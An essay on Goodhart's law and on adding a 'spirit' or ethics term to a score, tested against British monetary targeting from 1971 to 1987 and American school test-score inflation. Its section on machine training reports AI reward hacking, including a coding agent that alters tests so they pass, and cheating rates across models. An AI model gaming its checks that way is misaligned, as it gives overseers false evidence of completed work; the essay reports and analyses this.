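# Goodhart's Law and the proposal to write the spirit of the exercise into the score

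## What Goodhart's law says, and the proposal to add the spirit to the score

Goodhart's law is the observation that once people use a measure as a target, it tends to stop tracking what they chose it to track. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a longtime adviser at the Bank of England, who made the point in a 1975 remark about monetary policy. Other writers have since found the same pattern in exam results, sales figures and citation counts. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers face it whenever they train a system to raise a number.

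A common reply to Goodhart's law is that the score was incomplete. On this view, whoever wrote the score is at fault for leaving out something that mattered, and the fix is to add a term for it, such as profit, ethics, or the spirit of the exercise. Whether this works is largely an empirical question, and enough people have tried it that there is evidence.

### Two wordings of the law

Goodhart said at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" as soon as "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he called this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. Each central bank had targeted the measure of the money supply that had the steadiest relationship with national income, and the relationship then broke down worst for the measures they had picked.

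Most people know the law by a different sentence, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, traces it to a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. Goodhart regards her sentence as a restatement of his own concept, but his original, though similar, makes a different claim.

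Goodhart's sentence is about a relationship between two quantities, which can break down even when both are measured accurately. In an example from a Lancaster University teaching dialogue, officials try to slow population growth by restricting the sale of wedding rings. Couples marry without rings, or have children without marrying. The count of rings sold is still accurate and nobody has cheated, but the count no longer predicts births.

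Strathern's wording is about how good a measure is as evidence, and it introduces a target, which implies someone who has to hit it. It is also more absolute, because Strathern writes that a measure "ceases" to be good when it becomes a target, while Goodhart writes only that regularities "tend to" collapse. Taken literally, Strathern's claim is too strong, since exam grades still carry some information after generations of cramming. Goodhart's hedge is the better guide because it leaves room to ask how much a measure loses, and under how much pressure.

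### A car dealer's bonus

The owner of a car dealership pays her sales staff a bonus for every car they sell. Her *goal* is what she wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. In this case, she wants a business that makes money over the years. The number of cars sold is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity she uses in place of the goal. The *score* is the total that earns a seller a reward, here the monthly bonus. For a while the proxy works well, because selling more cars usually means making more money.

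*Optimisation pressure* is how hard and how widely the seller searches for ways to raise the score. A bonus that makes up most of the seller's income creates much more of it than a small bonus on top of a good salary. Under enough pressure, the seller discovers that the easiest way to sell one more car is to price it below cost, which raises the bonus but loses the business money. This is an example of *reward hacking*, which is earning a high score in a way that defeats the goal the score stands for.

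The term comes from AI research, but people do it too. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and it ranked staff on internal leaderboards by how much they used it. According to SUCCESS's *‘Tokenmaxxing’ Is the New Quiet Quitting*, some employees gave the company's in-house tool meaningless or redundant tasks to raise their figures. Amazon had officially said the figures would not count in performance reviews, so even a score with no formal reward can create pressure. In Search Engine Journal's *AI Agents Will Game Your SEO Metrics*, the MIT computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell describes a robot vacuum cleaner that researchers rewarded each time it picked up dirt. The robot learned to dump the dirt on the floor and pick it up again.

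### Four ways a proxy fails

These stories are similar, but their mechanisms differ. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four types, which often occur together.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. In the simplest model, M = G + noise, where M is the proxy and G is the goal. Picking the option with the highest M selects partly for high G and partly for lucky noise, so the winner's G is predictably lower than its M. If G and the noise are independent bell curves, centred on zero and equally wide, an option that scores 10 on M has an expected G of 5. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), a summary from the research institute that published Garrabrant's work, gives the example of height as a proxy for basketball ability.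 Height helps, but the best player is only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable for any inexact measure. A forum reply, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that it is not Goodhart's law. The objection has some merit, because the relationship between M and G does not collapse in the simple model. A higher M still means a higher expected G, and choosing by M is still the best available policy, though the winner is less good than it looks.

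*Extremal* failure is more serious. It happens when the pressure pushes conditions into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit may predict damage well on ordinary days but badly in a hurricane. Even with perfect instruments, a simple rule fitted to ordinary conditions can fail at the extremes, where effects that were too small to notice may become large.

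*Causal* failure occurs when someone changes a quantity that was correlated with the goal but did not cause it. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2018) gives the example of students who sit near the front of the class, who typically get better grades. If the teacher moves the weakest students to the front, the correlation will probably disappear.

*Adversarial* failure occurs only when there is a second party with its own aims. In the usual example, which may be legend, the British offered a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, and some people bred cobras to kill them and collect it. The car seller is another example.

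### The case for specifying more variables

Defenders of the added term can start from that seller, who did exactly what the pay formula rewarded. The owner cared about profit but left it out of the formula. If she had included it alongside the number of cars, selling at a loss would have reduced the seller's pay, and the problem would not have arisen.

On this view, most supposed examples of Goodhart's law arise in the same way. Somebody has several requirements in mind, sums them up in a word like "good" or "polite", writes down only one, and is then surprised to get only that one. A customer who asks a pharmacist for a good medicine, while privately holding four conditions, has no grounds for complaint if the pharmacist guesses two, because the customer should have named all four. Discovering the missing variable afterwards is not much of an excuse either. A designer can imagine beforehand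 how someone might satisfy the formula while defeating its purpose, and add a variable to guard against each possibility. If she cannot turn "good" into variables, she should expect trouble, but the cause is her unfinished specification.

Much of this is sound advice, and Manheim recommends a good deal of it, including imagining abuses in advance, which he calls "pre-gaming". He points out that a weighted sum of height, athleticism, skill and experience predicts basketball ability better than height alone, and that several measures together are likely to be harder to game because they typically demand different behaviour. His best point is that a score gives no weight to anything it omits. If reading and arithmetic each make up 50% of a school's measured results, then science, art and physical education count for 0%. Even a crude measure, such as hours spent in art classes, is better than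 none, because it relieves some of the pressure to abolish them.

Still, Manheim calls the weighted sum "only a partial solution" as long as nobody has a clear causal model of the ability in question. He also notes that a school that counts classroom hours discourages lesson planning, but if it then requires planning, consultation and every other useful activity by name, teachers lose the freedom to do what would help their own students most.

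The first reply to the argument accepts the car seller example but denies that it generalises. Profit is one variable with an established method of accounting, while "good" is a loose bundle of variables that people have been trying to identify for thousands of years without fully succeeding. A designer may list nine of them correctly and still fail because of another that nobody thought to mention, since it never varied in ordinary life. Temperature is a far simpler idea, yet people took centuries to get from wanting to measure hot and cold to a physical definition.

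I think the point about unvarying background is the strong part of this reply, because it does not depend on designers being lazy.

Extremal failure arises when optimisation pressure changes the very things that used to stay constant. A designer who has only seen the world without that pressure has little reason to list them.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth distinguishes three kinds of proxy: those that ignore some of the features that matter, those that cover the right features with the wrong weights, and those that merely correlate with something else. He also examines when maximising a proxy does harm. Adding variables is a natural remedy for a proxy that ignores features, but it helps much less when the weights are wrong or the correlation is fragile.

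### The proposal as a formula

In symbols, the proposal is

score = M + λE

where M is the original measure, E is the *spirit term*, a part added to measure whether the scored party respected the purpose behind M, and λ (lambda) is the weight of E. An *ethics term* is a spirit term that measures moral conduct. The weight works as an exchange rate: one unit of E is worth λ units of M.

The exchange rate matters even in the dealer's case. Suppose the owner pays the seller $200 per car plus 10% of the profit on it, so that λ is 0.1. If he sells a car for $1,500 below cost, he earns $200 and loses $150, so he is still $50 better off and will make the sale. He gains from any sale at a loss of less than $2,000. Doubling the profit share lowers that limit to $1,000, but no finite weight brings it to zero while the owner still pays per car. She could pay on profit alone, but that would replace the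 measure rather than add to it.

That calculation assumes that she can measure profit perfectly. In general, a designer wants some quality Q but can put only a measurement of it into the formula, so E = μ(Q), where μ (mu) is the act of measuring. A commenter on the forum post *All I know is Goodhart* illustrates this distinction with beauty as one particular person defines it. Nobody can yet find that quality directly, and perhaps nobody ever will. So E is itself a proxy, and it can fail in any of the four ways that M can.

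Profit is a mild case. The owner wants long-term profit, but her formula contains the margin on this month's sales, which a seller can raise by pushing customers into purchases they regret. The damage would show up later in fewer repeat sales and less satisfied customers, as Manheim observes of overzealous selling in general. No accounts record honesty or the spirit of an exercise, so somebody has to look at the conduct and decide whether it was honest or in that spirit.

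### Scores in machine training

AI developers use scores of this kind in *reinforcement learning*, a form of training in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earned more reward. The *policy* is the system under training, seen as a rule for choosing actions. For some tasks, a program can work out the reward, for instance by checking whether code passes tests. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a September 2026 essay, describes how developers run models through endless automatically graded tasks to teach them skills such as coding. No simple program can grade whether an answer is helpful or kind, so developers can collect human judgements and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict how people would rate an output. The *judge* is the person or model that decides how much of a term the policy has earned.

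AI models can also score well without meeting the goal behind the score. Exame's *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026) describes a coding agent that is supposed to repair a program but instead alters the tests so that they pass, and adds that "cheating" here implies no human intention to deceive. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes such behaviour as satisfying the letter of the training but not necessarily its spirit. Heute's *Diese KI-Modelle tricksen am häufigsten* reports figures from the security company Gray Swan that show how widely the rate varies between current models, from 0.8% of ordinary tasks for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

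In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu also blames reinforcement learning on imperfect metrics for cheating and sycophancy, but he recommends simpler metrics and narrower applications instead of adding to the score. He asks whose objectives a system should serve. That question makes a spirit term harder to write, because people who disagree about the purpose of an exercise will disagree about what E should measure.

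Seven cases, from British banking to coding models, test the proposal. The same questions apply to each: what the designer scored, what the designer wanted, what anyone added to the score or stated beside it, who judged the added part, and what happened. The choice of judge matters because, as Goodhart noted, authorities who set a target often want to show success and may hold back when they see the other side manipulating the result. A rising score is not enough to answer the last question, which requires a *held-out measure*, a measure of the goal that is not part of the score and is used only to check it.

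## British monetary control, 1971 to 1986

Goodhart wrote his 1975 paper after the Bank of England had spent four years trying to steer the economy through the quantity of money. Officials wanted economic growth without rising inflation but could set neither directly, so they used the growth of the money supply as a proxy. When the results were disappointing, they added a penalty for banks that expanded too fast, and some years later they added more measures of money.

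The usual proxy was *broad money*, or M3, which counts the public's notes and coin plus UK residents' deposits with UK banks. Sterling M3 (£M3) leaves out deposits in foreign currencies. *Narrow money*, or M1, counts only cash and sterling deposits available on demand.

### An equation to steer by

In the 1960s British officials paid little attention to the money supply and put ceilings on bank lending instead. The International Monetary Fund, which lent to Britain repeatedly in that decade, paid it more attention. In October 1968 the Bank of England formed a group to test the Fund's assumption that the demand for money was stable. In *The 1981 Budget*, the historian Duncan Needham writes that the group was hostile to the idea at first but came to accept much of it.

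The demand for money is the amount that people and firms choose to hold. It should rise with their incomes, because they have more payments to make, and fall when interest rates rise, because cash earns nothing while a bond pays. In a simplified form,

log M = a + b log Y − c r

where M is the quantity of money, Y is national income in current prices, r is the interest rate, and a, b and c are numbers that economists estimate from past data. If those three numbers stay put, a central bank can pick the income it wants and read off the money that goes with it. If money then grows faster, the bank raises r.

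Goodhart and Andrew Crockett reported the group's results in *The importance of money* (1970). Changes in money had tended to come before changes in income, and Goodhart and Crockett took a consistent lead as evidence, at least at first sight, that money was the cause. A follow-up study at the Bank judged equations of this type accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". Hacche (1974) quoted that judgement when he re-examined the equations in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*.

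### Competition and Credit Control

He had to re-examine them because of a reform in September 1971, Competition and Credit Control, which scrapped the lending ceilings, left banks free to compete for business and relied on interest rates to hold broad money in check. The Chancellor (the finance minister), Anthony Barber, wanted the economy to grow by 5% in real terms. In March 1972 the Bank used the equations to calculate that M3 would have to grow by about 20% to accommodate this without a significant rise in interest rates. Officials turned that forecast into an unpublished target, so that faster M3 growth would be a signal to raise rates.

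M3 grew by 27% in 1972/73 and by 25% the next year, against an unpublished limit of 15%. By December 1973, when the authorities in effect gave up the policy, it had risen by 72% in all, according to Needham. The gap between money growth and income growth then reversed. In 1975/76 national income in current prices rose by 26% and M3 by only 9%. A monetarist could answer that the earlier money growth was raising prices after a delay, and Britain's highest inflation on record did follow the boom. But a link with a long delay is not much help in deciding current interest rates.

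*The supplementary special deposits scheme*, a 1982 Bank of England review, traced the trouble to the way banks now raised funds. A bank that wanted to lend more bid for large deposits in the wholesale market, at whatever interest rate was needed to attract them. Broad money therefore followed the demand for loans, which had little to do with how much money people wished to hold at a given income.

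Raising interest rates to slow M3 could make it grow faster. Banks tied overdraft rates to a base rate that moved slowly, while wholesale deposit rates moved at once, so a rise in interest rates tended to lift deposit rates above overdraft rates. A company that borrowed £1 million at 11% and deposited it at 13% would make £20,000 a year, and M3 would rise by £1 million although nobody had produced or bought anything. Bankers called this round tripping. During 1973 bank lending to the private sector grew by 33% and M3 by 28%, while M1 grew by less than 6%.

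Goodhart opened the paper, later reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart 1984), by describing running the new system as "troublesome and at times unhappy". He conceded that the case for using the money supply to guide policy depended on stable demand for money, and that events since the 1960s had shown this assumption to be weak.

### The corset

The Prime Minister, Edward Heath, did not want higher interest rates, and in November 1973 the government told the Bank to find a way of controlling money without them. The result was the supplementary special deposits scheme, known as the corset, which was in force three times between December 1973 and June 1980.

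A commercial bank's score is its profit, and the corset subtracted a penalty from it. The authorities set a permitted growth rate for each bank's interest-bearing deposits, and a bank that exceeded it had to place money with the Bank of England at no interest. Under the first version, the bank placed 5% of the excess up to one percentage point over the limit, 25% of the next two points and 50% of anything beyond. In the notation of the previous section, E was a bank's excess growth and λ was negative. The penalty was calculated from the bank's monthly figures, so no one had to judge motives.

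The penalty was severe at the top rate. A bank well over its limit that took in another £100 at 12% interest had to lodge £50 of it at no interest. It could lend only the other £50, so it had to charge the borrower 24% just to cover its own interest bill.

Banks had a cheaper option, which was to guarantee a company's borrowing instead of lending to it. For example, a manufacturer wants £1 million for three months. The bank signs a *bill*, the manufacturer's written promise to pay, and so guarantees it. The manufacturer then sells the bill to another company, which would otherwise have put its spare cash on deposit. The buyer gets an asset about as safe and as easy to sell as a bank's certificate of deposit, and the bank still bears the risk. But no loan or deposit appears on the bank's balance sheet, so the transaction doesn't add to £M3 or to the deposits that the corset penalised.

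Officials and traders knew about this and called it the bill leak. Bills held outside the banks rose from £150 million in early 1978, before the third corset, to nearly £2,700 million in the second quarter of 1980. They fell back below £500 million after the corset ended.

Other ways around the corset exploited its timing and exemptions. Banks that expected it to return had a reason to build up deposits beforehand, since the limit started from their existing level. Between the second and third corsets, the penalised deposits grew by 21% and £M3 by only 14%. The authorities responded by backdating the starting level. Hansard (1978), the official record, shows that a minister had warned Parliament in February 1978 that they might do so. Small banks were exempt, and they grew disproportionately during the third corset.

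From September 1979 the Bank of England published the bills as part of a wider measure of liquidity, and City analysts were already quoting their own "adjusted" £M3, which included them. But the Bank argued against extending the penalty to bills. Companies would then have lent to each other directly, or large firms would have issued bills without a bank's name on them, and officials would have found either harder to measure than the existing bills.

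When the corset ended in June 1980, much of the business hidden by the banks returned to their books. £M3 grew by over 5% in the month to mid-July and by over 7% in three months. The wider measure, which already included the bills, grew by over 4% in the same three months, so part of the jump in £M3 was probably existing lending returning to the books. Nobody could say with confidence how large that part was, and the Bank made no explicit correction to the target.

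According to the Bank's review, the corset restrained bidding for wholesale deposits and reduced round tripping, but its effect is hard to isolate because each corset came with other measures, such as higher interest rates or spending cuts. In the first period, demand for credit weakened anyway as the economy turned down.

### Asking the banks

British authorities also used the older method of making requests to banks. Between September 1973 and February 1975 they asked banks not to pay more than a stated rate on deposits of up to £10,000. In October 1979 the government abolished exchange controls, which left UK residents free to deposit and borrow sterling abroad. A bank could then escape the corset by booking the same business through an overseas office, and the Governor of the Bank of England asked UK banks not to do this.

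The Governor was asking banks to respect the purpose of the corset where its formula did not apply. He alone judged whether they complied, and the Bank of England mentions no penalty for ignoring him. The Bank also concedes that the request could not cover foreign banks and was not a lasting solution.

The evidence on whether UK banks complied with the request not to book loans abroad is thin. If the corset had driven much business offshore, that business should have returned when the corset ended. The first monthly figures suggested some return, but fuller quarterly figures showed UK residents' sterling deposits and borrowing abroad falling by only £0.2 billion, and the fall soon reversed. Over the same period, the bill leak shrank by more than £2 billion. This is consistent with the request having worked, but equally consistent with bills, which banks could still guarantee at home, having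 been the more convenient way around the corset.

### Targets from 1976 to 1987

In July 1976 the Labour Chancellor, Denis Healey, announced Britain's first published target for M3. By then the Bank had no working equation to support the target. In *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, Hotson (2010), a former junior economist at the Bank, quotes the conclusion of a 1977 internal note that there was no obvious simple equation for M3.

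The target had other uses. It reassured financial markets, and it put pressure on public spending, through an accounting identity:

growth in £M3 ≈ government borrowing − government bonds sold to the public + bank lending + flows from abroad

A Chancellor who has promised to limit growth in the money supply will find it harder to borrow. One Bank of England director wrote in 1975 of getting "a tighter rope round the Chancellor's neck". So the government was now being scored too, on a measure that officials valued partly for the discipline it imposed.

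Until 1979, when £M3 left its target range, the Bank either adjusted policy or explained why it didn't need to, and a small circle of City analysts decided whether to believe the explanation. Hotson thinks this worked tolerably well. The Conservative government that took office in 1979 made the targets more ambitious and far more prominent. Its *Medium-Term Financial Strategy* of March 1980 set a range of 7–11% for £M3 growth in 1980/81, with growth to fall to about 6% by 1983/84. Journalists began to treat each month's figure as a pass or a fail. Three months later, the end of the corset sent the figures up.

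The table compares plans and results for broad money in selected years, with the 1970s figures from Needham.

| Year | Planned growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1972/73 | 20% (unpublished) | 27% |
| 1973/74 | at most 15% (unpublished) | 25% |
| 1976/77 | 9–13% | 8% |
| 1977/78 | 9–13% | 16% |
| 1978/79 | 8–12% | 11% |
| 1980/81 | 7–11% | far above the range |
| 1986/87 | 11–15% | 19% |

The government could lower £M3 without slowing bank lending by selling bonds, because a company that buys a government bond pays for it out of its bank deposit, which reduces £M3. In the early 1980s the government sold more bonds than it needed to cover its borrowing. Some people at the Bank doubted that this "overfunding" did much good. Overfunding ended in 1985, £M3 overshot its range, and that October the Chancellor, by then Nigel Lawson, suspended the target. In 1986 he announced a much higher range,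 11–15%, which he called more realistic, according to Hansard's *Monetary policy*, but broad money grew by 19%. He set no broad-money target for 1987/88, as a minister confirmed in Hansard (1987).

### Whether several measures did better than one

The Bank had proposed M1 as a second target alongside £M3 as early as November 1977. A Treasury official objected that the Governor's real interest in M1 was that it would give the Bank more say over interest rates. After the overshoot of 1980, the government kept £M3 as its yardstick in the March 1981 Budget, with a range of 6–10%, but also began to give weight to the exchange rate and other indicators. A year later it applied a single range of 8–12% to three aggregates: £M3, M1 and PSL2, a broader measure that included building society deposits. In Hansard (1982), the Chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, presented this as making explicit how he already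 used a range of evidence.

Several measures were clearly better evidence than one. In the summer of 1980 £M3 was growing far too fast by the official standard, and following it alone would have meant raising interest rates. But Britain was in a deep recession, the pound was strong and inflation was falling from its peak of 22% in May. The Governor, Gordon Richardson, compared £M3 to a garden thermometer that reads warm when there is frost on the trees. The government cut its main interest rate by one point in July and by two more in November, although £M3 was still overshooting its target. Inflation, the held-out measure here, kept falling. Across the whole economy it fell from 17% in 1979–80 to 4% in 1984–85, while the government revised its money targets more than once.

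The multiple targets were worse as a constraint on the government. M1 and £M3 can move in opposite directions for ordinary reasons. When interest rates rise, for example, people move money from current accounts into deposits that only £M3 includes. With three aggregates and an exchange rate to look at, ministers could usually find one that supported what they had decided to do. Hotson remarks that "everyone could focus on what they liked best". In 1984 Lawson dropped the targets for M1 and PSL2 and introduced one for M0, which is mostly cash. Hotson says that the two dropped aggregates were overshooting, but Lawson said in his Budget speech (Hansard, 1984) that M1 was at the top of its range and PSL2 a little above. The government chose the measures and ranges by which others would judge it, and it could change them when they became awkward.

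### How much of the breakdown was gaming?

The bill leak is a fair example of reward hacking, but much of the rest is not, because the people involved weren't trying to defeat a monetary target. Competition and Credit Control was supposed to make banks compete, which led them to bid for deposits. The equations were estimated on data from years when ceilings had held lending down, so they described a banking system that the reform then abolished. Later, banks moved into mortgages, which building societies had dominated, and bank lending for house purchase rose from £2.5 billion to £4.7 billion between May 1980 and November 1981. A civil service dispute in 1981 also distorted the money figures.

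It is unclear whether the authorities applied much pressure to M3 in 1972 and 1973. Needham points out that Heath cared more about his public growth target than about the unpublished money target. If the money target was missed because the Prime Minister would not raise interest rates, that was a failure of will, and a perfect measure would not have prevented it.

A better test of the law would compare measures that officials tried to control with measures they left alone. Richard Coghlan's *A transactions demand for money* (1978) found that the equation for M1, which was not yet a target, had held up reasonably well through the 1970s. Goodhart's Law could explain this, but so could the fact that M1 excluded most of the wholesale deposits that deregulation had freed. The M1 equation also failed in the early 1980s, after banks began paying interest on current accounts. The Swiss and Canadian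 central banks did target narrow money, yet their equations for it were still fairly stable at the end of the 1970s.

The American economist Robert Lucas published a related argument in 1976. The numbers in an economic model, such as a, b and c above, partly reflect how people expected policy to work when the data were collected. When the policy changes, people revise their plans, so the numbers change too. A company treasurer who learns that the Bank will raise interest rates whenever the money supply exceeds its target will arrange her deposits differently, without cheating anyone. Goodhart suggests in *Goodhart's law* that his version spread more widely because it was simpler to present. Lucas's version calls for a more demanding remedy, since economists would need a model of what people want and what constrains them to work out how they would respond to an untried rule. Switching to another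 monetary aggregate with a good statistical record would not provide such a model.

According to Hotson, the Bank's statisticians had its most reliable money equation, which related the demand for banknotes to consumer spending. The Bank used it to tell its printing works in Essex how many notes to expect to print. Nobody was trying to control the number of banknotes, though deregulation also gave people little reason to change how many they carried.

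## Examinations and teaching to the test

The popular wording of Goodhart's law came from writing about examinations. It appears in Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which cites an earlier version from Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

Keith Hoskin distinguishes accountability, which he calls an invention of modernity, from responsibility, which means looking after what others have entrusted to you and answering for it. In Strathern's summary, his account centers on the written examination with a numerical mark. A mark records how a student did, but once everyone expects a certain mark, that mark also becomes the standard the student ought to reach.

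Strathern applied this to the "2.1", or upper second-class degree, the second-highest class that British universities award. She argued that the more people expect students to get a 2.1, the worse it distinguishes one student from another. An employer learns a good deal from an applicant's 2.1 if only 30 students in a class of 100 did that well or better, but little if 85 did, even if all 85 deserved it.

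### Campbell's law

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about a year before Goodhart. In a paper on evaluating social programmes, he proposed that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the social process it was meant to monitor. He took his evidence seriously but admitted most of it was anecdotal.

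According to *Goodhart and Campbell converged independently*, a short note on Jeff Rodamar's 2018 investigation of who came first, Campbell presented his idea in May and October 1974, and Goodhart presented his in July 1975. Manheim also puts Campbell first, though Manheim and Garrabrant say only that Campbell arguably has precedence. Campbell seems to have the better claim, at least to the popular version about measures and targets, which is closer to his idea than to Goodhart's original sentence.

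Campbell's clearest example came from Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, where private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind and were paid according to how much each child's test score rose. An outside evaluator discovered that they were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal had been to raise scores on that one test, but most people thought what they had done was a scandal. Anyone who blames Goodhart's law on incomplete scores ought to accept the contractors' defence, which is the same as the car seller's, because the contract left out what the schools really wanted.

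### Four ways to raise a test score

Campbell noted that people were still arguing about a milder practice, drilling pupils on similar questions from other tests. The argument is hard to settle while "teaching to the test" covers so many practices. A teacher under pressure to raise maths scores can respond in at least four ways, and the pupils' results on a second test that nobody has prepared for would depend on which one the teacher chose.

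| Response | What the teacher does | Rewarded test | Unfamiliar test of the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better teaching | Explains fractions more clearly | Rises | Rises |
| Narrowed teaching | Drops topics that rarely come up | Rises | Rises on the topics kept, falls on those dropped |
| Coaching | Drills the usual wording and format | Rises | Little change |
| Cheating | Corrects pupils' answer sheets | Rises | No change |

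The categories in the table overlap in practice. Practising past papers teaches some maths as well as some tricks, and dropping a topic may be sensible if it was not worth the time. But the differences between the categories are why researchers who study score inflation look for a held-out test. If scores rise only on the rewarded test, something other than better teaching is probably responsible for much of the gain.

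### A district that changed tests

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor, urban American school district. Until the spring of 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which they call Test C. From 1987 it used a similar one, Test B, and it published each school's results. In 1990 the researchers gave the old Test C to 840 third-graders, aged about eight or nine, in 36 schools.

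The table gives the median school's maths score in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is the national average for the spring of third grade, and each 0.1 is one month of a ten-month school year.

| | 1986 | 1987 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test C (the district's test until 1986) | 4.25 | – | 3.83 |
| Test B (the district's test from 1987) | – | 3.7 | 4.3 |

Scores fell by about half a school year when the district switched to Test B, partly because it had newer and tougher national norms. Three years later they had recovered, and a parent reading the published figures would have concluded that maths was improving. But on the old test, Test C, third-graders in 1990 were four months behind the third-graders of 1986. When the researchers adjusted the two tests to norms from about the same time, the median school scored six months lower on Test C than on Test B.

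Pupils might not have tried on a test that didn't count. To check this, the researchers gave another group a parallel form of Test B, with different questions in the same style and no consequences. The results came within one month of the official ones. Neither lack of effort nor memorised answers to particular questions can therefore explain much of the gap, although a benefit from recent practice may have hidden some of either effect.

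The researchers also wrote a test that covered the same content as Test B in other formats, including open-ended questions. They tried it in two other districts to allow for its greater difficulty. Pupils in the first district still scored 15 percentile points lower in maths on this test than on the official one, and 7 points lower in reading. The evidence from reading was weaker in general. The median school did about equally well in reading on Tests B and C in 1990, perhaps because its score on Test B had hardly recovered since the switch.

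Richard Phelps, a defender of testing, complains in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that the case for score inflation relies heavily on this one study of "an unidentified school district with unidentified tests". The complaint is fair, because nobody can repeat the study. But the researchers could get access only by keeping the district anonymous. Districts that benefit from high scores have little reason to let outsiders check them. Many refused to take part because of the burden and the political risk, and one withdrew a few weeks before testing.

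### Kentucky and Texas

If teachers will teach whatever is on the test, an obvious remedy is to write a better test. Lorrie Shepard, who worked on the 1991 study, recalls in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (Issues in Science and Technology) that when schools tested only simple skills, teachers didn't spend time on higher-order thinking. Kentucky tried the remedy in the early 1990s with the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), which relied heavily on written answers and portfolios of pupils' work. Schools could earn rewards or face sanctions depending on their results. A critical account from the Hoover Institution cites an estimate that KIRIS cost between $120 million and $254 million in 1995–96 alone.

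Scores went up. White (1997), in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*, reported gains in every content area in elementary, middle and high schools. The obvious held-out measure was the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils, with no consequences for their schools. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared the two in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998). Between 1992 and 1996, Kentucky's maths gains on KIRIS were about four times its gains on NAEP. In fourth-grade reading, KIRIS scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while NAEP scores did not improve. (A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are. A gain of one would lift an average pupil above roughly 84% of the original group.)

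In an earlier survey, *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), Kentucky teachers attributed their schools' initial gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge. The teachers also reported broad changes to their lessons, so the better test had changed teaching, but it had not made the scores trustworthy. Education Week (1998) reported that reviewers advising lawmakers were "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" based on the system as it stood.

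Kentucky's NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998, and people argued about whether schools had produced the gain by excluding pupils with disabilities. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reported that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's own reading test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first announced. The correction depended on the state test, which is a little awkward. The worry was still reasonable, because a held-out test can mislead if someone with an interest in the result influences who takes it.

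Texas had a more conventional test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils. The state released the questions each year and then wrote new ones that were very similar in format and content, which made coaching easy.

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared fourth-graders in 1994 with those in 1998. On NAEP, reading scores rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. On TAAS they rose by 0.31 to 0.49, with larger gains for black and Hispanic pupils than for white pupils. Officials had credited the programme with narrowing the racial gap in achievement, but the NAEP reading scores gave little support for this. Klein and colleagues suggest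 that black and Hispanic pupils may have gained more on TAAS because schools with many poor and minority pupils were under the most pressure and spent the most time on test preparation.

Researchers studied Kentucky and Texas because their gains were unusually large or their results looked odd, so they may not be typical. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) cite an earlier comparison of 26 states, in which state test trends between 2003 and 2005 exceeded NAEP trends by an average of 0.08 standard deviations. That is modest for two years, though it would add up if it continued. The excess for white pupils in Texas was about 0.18 over four years, a similar annual rate. Reardon and colleagues add that some of the difference may reflect real learning, because state tests and NAEP cover different material and pupils may have improved more on what their state taught.

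### What the tests improved

Supporters of test-based accountability can accept all of this and still argue that, without an external measure, schools can neglect pupils for years unnoticed. They consider some score inflation tolerable if pupils also learn more, and they see focusing on the test as desirable as long as it makes teachers concentrate on broad areas of knowledge. The Fordham Institute, an education think tank that favours accountability, argues that Campbell himself considered measurement essential and wanted safeguards against manipulation.

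There is good evidence of real learning, particularly in maths. Fourth-graders in Texas gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations on the NAEP maths test from 1992 to 1996, well above the national improvement. For comparison, Klein and colleagues put the effect of small classes on third-grade reading in Tennessee at about 0.25. TAAS scores overstated the improvement in Texas, but teachers could not have coached pupils for NAEP in the same way.

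Gains in one state might have had some other cause, so Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011) studied No Child Left Behind, the 2001 federal law that required every state to test pupils annually and sanction schools that fell short. The law changed less in states that already had similar systems. By comparing NAEP trends in those states with trends in the rest, Dee and Jacob estimated that the law had raised fourth-grade maths scores by about 0.2 standard deviations by 2007. They found no comparable improvement in reading.

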